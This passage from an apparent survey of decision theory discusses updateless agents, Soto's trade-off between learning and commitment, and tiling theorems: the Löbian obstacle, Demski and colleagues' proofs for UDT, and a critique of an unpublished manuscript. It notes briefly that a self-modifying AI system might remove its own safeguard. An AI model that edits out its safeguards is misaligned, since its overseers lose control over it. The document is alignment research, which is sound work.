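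Demski answered that the even odds could represent either an equal preference for both things or uncertainty about what people truly value. In the first case, Demski said, the AI should make rainbows. In the second, Geometric UDT does better by people's true values, whatever they are. Slepnev replied that adding "and both hypotheses care about all worlds" to the second case turns it into the first.

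The numbers support Slepnev. If people's true values are the nosy rainbow values, the fallback gives them 100 and UDT gives them 200. Geometric UDT guarantees each hypothesis at least as much as updating would, but not as much as UDT would. It does better than UDT whichever hypothesis is true only if we count just the world people actually live in, but nosy hypotheses also count other worlds. Demski came to see that his case for tying the AI's values to people's true values assumed that those values were not nosy, though he thought there might be another way to justify the assumption. One can still prefer the bargain as insurance against getting nothing, but that is a different argument from maximizing expected value.

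The bargain also protects the agent from some versions of Lizard World, but not the original. Suppose the lizards demand that the agent burn down its house every week. The agent ignores them, because updating would never lead it to do this and complying would harm the Earth hypothesis. The original lizards reward updateful behavior, which is the fallback. If the agent paid Omega, the Earth hypothesis would gain $4,950 but the lizard hypothesis would lose its reward, so a rule that allows no losses forbids the payment. This holds however improbable the lizards are and however small their reward is. In 2024, Demski hoped that a fair bargain would mostly ignore Lizard World as too greedy, but with this fallback the lizards can prevent the deal.

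### Learning against commitment

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no theory can avoid such trade-offs entirely. Learning a fact lets an agent choose better wherever the fact matters. But once the agent's action depends on the fact, it no longer coordinates with the versions of itself that would have learned the opposite, and others who predict this dependence can exploit the agent.

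In Chicken, an agent that thinks about its opponent may realize that the opponent has committed to daring, which gives the agent a reason to swerve. The agent may therefore prefer to commit to daring before it has thought much about the game, but if both players do this, they crash.

Soto argues that an agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit it as before, and if it does not, the agent is updateless. Theories can differ in which facts they update on, but he sees no general rule for choosing the right ones.

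In the strongest reply in the comments, Yudkowsky argued that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. If its earlier self wanted it to ignore a fact, it can know the fact and ignore it. As Soares and Fallenstein observed, such an agent can also choose to behave like one that updates.

Soto accepted this description and said that his argument did not depend on a fear of information. The agent must still decide in advance, using only its prior, whether its action will depend on a fact. Agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to coordinate. A commitment can look excellent under a prior only because the agent has not yet thought of the situations in which it is disastrous. Yudkowsky's reply shows that updatelessness is best according to a given prior, but Soto doubts that an agent will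 have a prior good enough to rely on forever.

A commenter suggested that agents could discourage early commitments by responding to them with some risk of a crash. Suppose both players have Alice's payoffs and could have agreed to take turns swerving, for an average of −0.5 each. If Alice dares with probability q against a player committed to daring, that player averages −10q, which is worse than taking turns if q is above 5%. At q = 5%, Alice averages −1.45, compared with −1 if she swerves. As with Yudkowsky's graded rejections in the ultimatum game, the threat is useful only against players who respond to it. Soto asked why the other player would not respond by committing to punish Alice's idea of fairness.

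Others propose that the agent update on its own calculations but not on its observations. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and would still pay Omega when the coin is physical. The proponent of this view in the discussion of Soto's post accepts that such an agent loses money when Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay similarly holds that an agent should be updateless about physics but learn about logic. Soto doubts that the two kinds of information can be separated sharply, and points out that other agents may still gain by committing before doing the calculations.

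Demski and Soto also discussed the game that Omega repeats on a single coin. Demski would have the agent accept the offer a finite number of times, or in some fraction of the weeks, so that it gets some of the benefit of being updateless without losing too much whichever way the coin landed. Soto objected that in any one week the agent must still either use what it knows about the coin or ignore it. Demski saw no conflict, since he claimed only that an agent can use that knowledge in some weeks and ignore it in the rest.

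## Whether an updateless agent would keep its own decision rule

An updateless agent already does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it should have no reason to rewrite its decision rule or build successors that use a different one. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no reason to remove them from itself or its successors, so that they repeat from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor.

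*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling in terms of trust. One decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. An agent's properties tile if it trusts its own later decisions. Whether it does depends on what modifications are possible. Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't tile. A CDT agent that expects a Newcomb predictor to examine it tomorrow will rewrite itself today to take only the closed box, because the rewriting causes the predictor to put the million there. Much of the interest in tiling comes from AI safety, since a system that can edit its own code might remove a safeguard.

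### Agents that require proof

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied tiling for agents that act only on proofs. Suppose a parent agent takes an action only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same rule. The parent cannot predict what the successor will do. Let X be the sentence "the successor's action b is safe".

1. PA proves that if the successor takes b, then □X, because that is the successor's rule.
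2. To approve the successor, the parent needs a proof that if the successor takes b, then X.
3. The implication □X → X would close the gap, but by Löb's theorem PA proves it only if PA already proves X.
4. The parent therefore has to prove in advance that b is safe, and do the same for every other action the successor might take.

By then the parent has done the successor's reasoning itself. Alignment Forum's *tiling agents* calls this inability to trust a successor the Löbian obstacle.

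A parent can approve a successor that uses PA if the parent's own theory assumes that PA is sound. But the successor lacks that assumption, so it can't approve a copy of itself in the same way. Each generation must use a weaker theory than the last. This is tolerable if the number of generations has a known limit, and *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* describes finite chains of this kind as fairly well understood. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) derives other limits on verifying self-modifications from computability theory, using programs whose behavior depends on their own descriptions.

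### Expected value instead of proof

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximizes expected utility only has to expect its successor to do at least as well as the alternatives, not prove that it never errs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something similar for logical inductors. In the long run, an inductor's probability for a sentence, conditional on the inductor later giving it a probability above p, is at least about p. This resembles □X → X, but it does not force the inductor to believe the sentence.

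Demski and colleagues prove that two versions of UDT tile, in what they call mathematical sketches. Armstrong did not prove this for any agent. In Demski and colleagues' setup, some of the agent's actions modify its policy by forcing particular responses to particular observations. For each of these actions, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

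UDT 1.1, which picks the whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself if the value of a policy depends only on the behavior it produces. Under this assumption, any self-modifying policy has an equally good substitute, in which the agent imitates the modification and afterwards chooses to do what the modified agent would have done. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a world could give agents less utility for keeping their decision rule.

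Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, since a single calculation settles everything and leaves no later decision to trust. They want a theorem that allows for an agent that cannot predict its own later choices. UDT 1.0 suits this better because it chooses a response to each observation separately. Their main theorem says that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, under five assumptions:

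1. A self-modifying action forces the response to exactly one other observation, and the forced response is not itself a self-modification.
2. The action is worth the same as its imitation combined with the forced response.
3. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what the rule will select.
4. For any two observations, the agent is certain that the response that looks best on one of them by itself also belongs to the best pair of responses.
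5. If the agent supposes that it will give whatever response belongs to the best pair, it expects at least as much utility as that pair is worth.

For the proof, let m be a self-modifying action on observation o that forces response b on observation o′. Let V(a) be the expected utility, under the prior, of doing a on o, and let V(a, b) be the expected utility, under the prior, of doing a on o and b on o′. Let V\* be the highest V(a, b) among pairs where a is not a self-modification.

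1. By the second assumption, V(m) equals V(imitation of m, b), which is at most V\*.
2. By the fifth, some ordinary action on o is worth at least V\*, on the supposition that the agent does on o′ whatever belongs to the best pair.
3. By the fourth, this supposition is the same as supposing that the agent does on o′ what looks best there by itself.
4. By the third, the agent is already certain that it will do so, and the supposition adds nothing.
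5. So some ordinary action a has V(a) ≥ V(m).

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later manuscript, summarizes the requirements as a coherent prior and logical omniscience. Coherence means that the agent's expectations obey the laws of probability, so it can replace one supposition with another when it is certain the two are equivalent. The fifth assumption is the main one that requires omniscience. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

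The agent cannot be fully omniscient, because if it already knew which action it would take, its expected utilities for the other actions would be undefined. The theorem requires the agent to know the value of its best choice without knowing which choice that is. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, which Demski and colleagues identify as another weakness.

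### Two buttons

The fourth assumption fails in a game that Demski and colleagues use to illustrate the weakness of UDT 1.0. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, learns that it is on its second try, and presses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing.

Let q be the prior probability that the other press is green, and suppose it does not depend on this press. Pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so the agent presses red if q is below 1/3. As in the earlier choice between $10 and $20, the agent makes its belief true by acting on it, and it earns $5.

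Suppose that on the first press the agent can also press green and rewire itself to press green the second time. This is worth $10, and pressing red is worth at most $5, so UDT 1.0 strictly prefers to rewire itself. Step 3 of the proof fails because green belongs to the best pair but red looks best by itself. If q is above 1/3, the agent presses green both times and gains nothing by rewiring. UDT 1.1 chooses green both times for any q.

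Here the failure to tile is an advantage, since the rewired agent earns twice as much. An agent can also tile while doing badly. In the earlier example, three offers are worth 1, 2 and 3, and refusing them all earns 10. If the agent is certain, whenever it considers one offer, that it accepts the other two, it accepts all three and gets 6. By the first assumption, a modification can change its response to only one other offer, and refusing only two offers still loses money. The fourth assumption holds for every pair of offers, so the agent keeps its rule and still gets 6. If it could change two other responses at once, it would modify itself and get 10.

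Demski and colleagues call their limits on self-modification severe but expect that they can relax them considerably. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

### Observing one's own calculations

A realistic agent cannot meet the fifth assumption, so Demski and colleagues sketch what a version for logical inductors would need. One requirement is that a bad early prior should not do too much harm. They model this with a counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent watches some demonstration tosses first. Omega then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads.

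If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration, the agent should pay when the probability of heads, given the demonstration, is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row that probability is 11/12, so the agent refuses. But if Omega averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, paying is best whatever the tosses showed. As in the earlier example with the bits X and Y, UDT uses only the evidence that Omega holds fixed. Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats the results of its own calculations in the same way, but they don't yet know how to build one.

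It is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by calculating. One proposal is to use the agent's entire list of prices, so that a policy says what to do given any such list. But on any day an inductor prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing all of the next day's prices is longer than any of them, so the inductor has not priced it.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction assigns probabilities to these long sentences as well. Writing Q for a possible price list for day n and Q(φ) for the price it gives to φ, it requires that

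Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ Pₙ₋₁(the prices on day n are Q) · Q(φ),

where the sum runs over a finite set of rounded price lists. Today's price is then the average of tomorrow's possible prices, and the move from one day to the next becomes an ordinary update on having seen Q. This gives the inductor an earlier state from which to evaluate policies, which ordinary inductors lack. The requirement is still too weak, however. An inductor could satisfy it by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, and any change would then be an event of probability zero.

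### A proof for an agent that is still learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience* combines Eisenstat's construction with the learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test hypotheses that promise rewards. The manuscript is unsigned and undated, but was online by June 2026. It is on the personal site of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics whose listed projects include a paper on cyclic ablation and a family of agency metrics. These projects match Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) and *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026), so the author is probably Eduard Kapelko.

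The manuscript seems to have received no reviews or replies. Proofs in this area can be checked more strictly. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have used Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to verify proofs of cooperation between programs like FairBot.

The manuscript's first step is simple and sound. If the agent misestimates the utility of its best pair of responses, so that the fifth assumption holds only up to an error ε, a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The other steps of the proof do not magnify the error.

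The manuscript next makes ε shrink. For each pair of responses, a hypothesis recommends the pair and promises a reward slightly below the pair's value. The guarantee that Oesterheld and colleagues proved then implies that the agent's average reward approaches the value of the best pair. The manuscript treats errors in the third and fourth assumptions similarly. It requires the inductor's probabilities to match actual frequencies and its estimates to track actual rewards, but only for the sentences the agent uses to compare actions.

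The result shows that, over many rounds, the average amount by which a self-modifying action looks better than the best ordinary one goes to zero. The agent might still prefer to modify itself in rare rounds. If modifications could be permanent, it could lose its decision rule for good in a single such round.

The main version also needs two conditions on the decision problem. One response to an observation must be best whatever the agent does on the other observation, and the probability of the other response must not depend on this one. The manuscript illustrates the need for the second condition with an example in which one action gives 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the other response, and a second action gives 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better by 0.1 for either response, but if it tends to occur with the bad response and the second action with the good one, the agent prefers the second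 action. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the prediction in place of the other response. The condition therefore excludes the kind of correlation that UDT was designed to handle.

The button game violates the first condition because pressing green is best only if the other press is also green. This is true for any prior the agent might have, so the manuscript's conditions exclude the game even when q is above 1/3 and the original coordination assumption holds.

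A further premise, called "Action-Coordination Honesty" in the manuscript, is more troubling. It requires that the action with the highest true value on each observation is not self-modifying. This assumes what a tiling theorem is supposed to prove, that no self-modifying action is truly better than the best ordinary action. The theorem adds only that the agent's estimates come to agree with this. In an appendix, an example meant to show that the new conditions are weaker than a stricter set violates one of the new conditions. A different example would fix this.

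The manuscript gives two ways to drop the independence condition. The first requires the agent's actual choice to be best against every possible response to the other observation. This version keeps the honesty premise and still excludes the button game, and the agent may fall short of the best overall result.

The second approach is more promising. The agent commits to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, but less and less frequently. By the fairness assumption, a self-modifying action is worth the same as some pair the agent has tried, so the action cannot be better than the best pair. The agent's average reward therefore approaches the value of the best pair. This argument needs neither the honesty premise nor the conditions on the payoffs of different pairs. It requires a long series of rounds with stable average payoffs, so it does not help an agent that decides only once.

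*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* found exploration an obstacle because an exploring agent does not always take the action it considers best. The manuscript avoids this problem by letting exploration become so rare that the average loss from it goes to zero.

Whether the second approach solves the button game depends on whether the agent chooses its two responses together or separately. In the manuscript's learning setup, the agent estimates the value of each pair and picks the best one, so it learns to press green twice. But choosing both responses together is the method of UDT 1.1. If an agent decides on each press separately and experiments on each independently, then when it tries green, the other press is almost always red. It therefore earns almost nothing from green and keeps pressing red, although rewiring itself would be worth $10. Other steps in the manuscript assume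 that the agent chooses separately, and the exploration theorem does not hold for such an agent.

### From updateless agents to trust between learners

There is still no tiling theorem for a logical inductor that follows UDT. In 2024 Demski's research agenda, *Seeking Collaborators*, mentioned a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for decisions based on logical induction. Demski hoped to improve it with ideas from open-minded updatelessness and from joint work with Soto on logically uncertain UDT. Demski and colleagues report that the joint work produced a version of UDT, but not a very good one, and that it yielded no tiling theorem.

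Demski has since given the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority. The newer project models trust between two logical inductors that update on what they learn. The first represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the second represents the progress of AI. The aim is to work out when the first should trust the second, which may know far more. *What Comes with Cheap Math*, a 2026 post with the same aim, says an AI model has made it possible to progress steadily on the mathematics.
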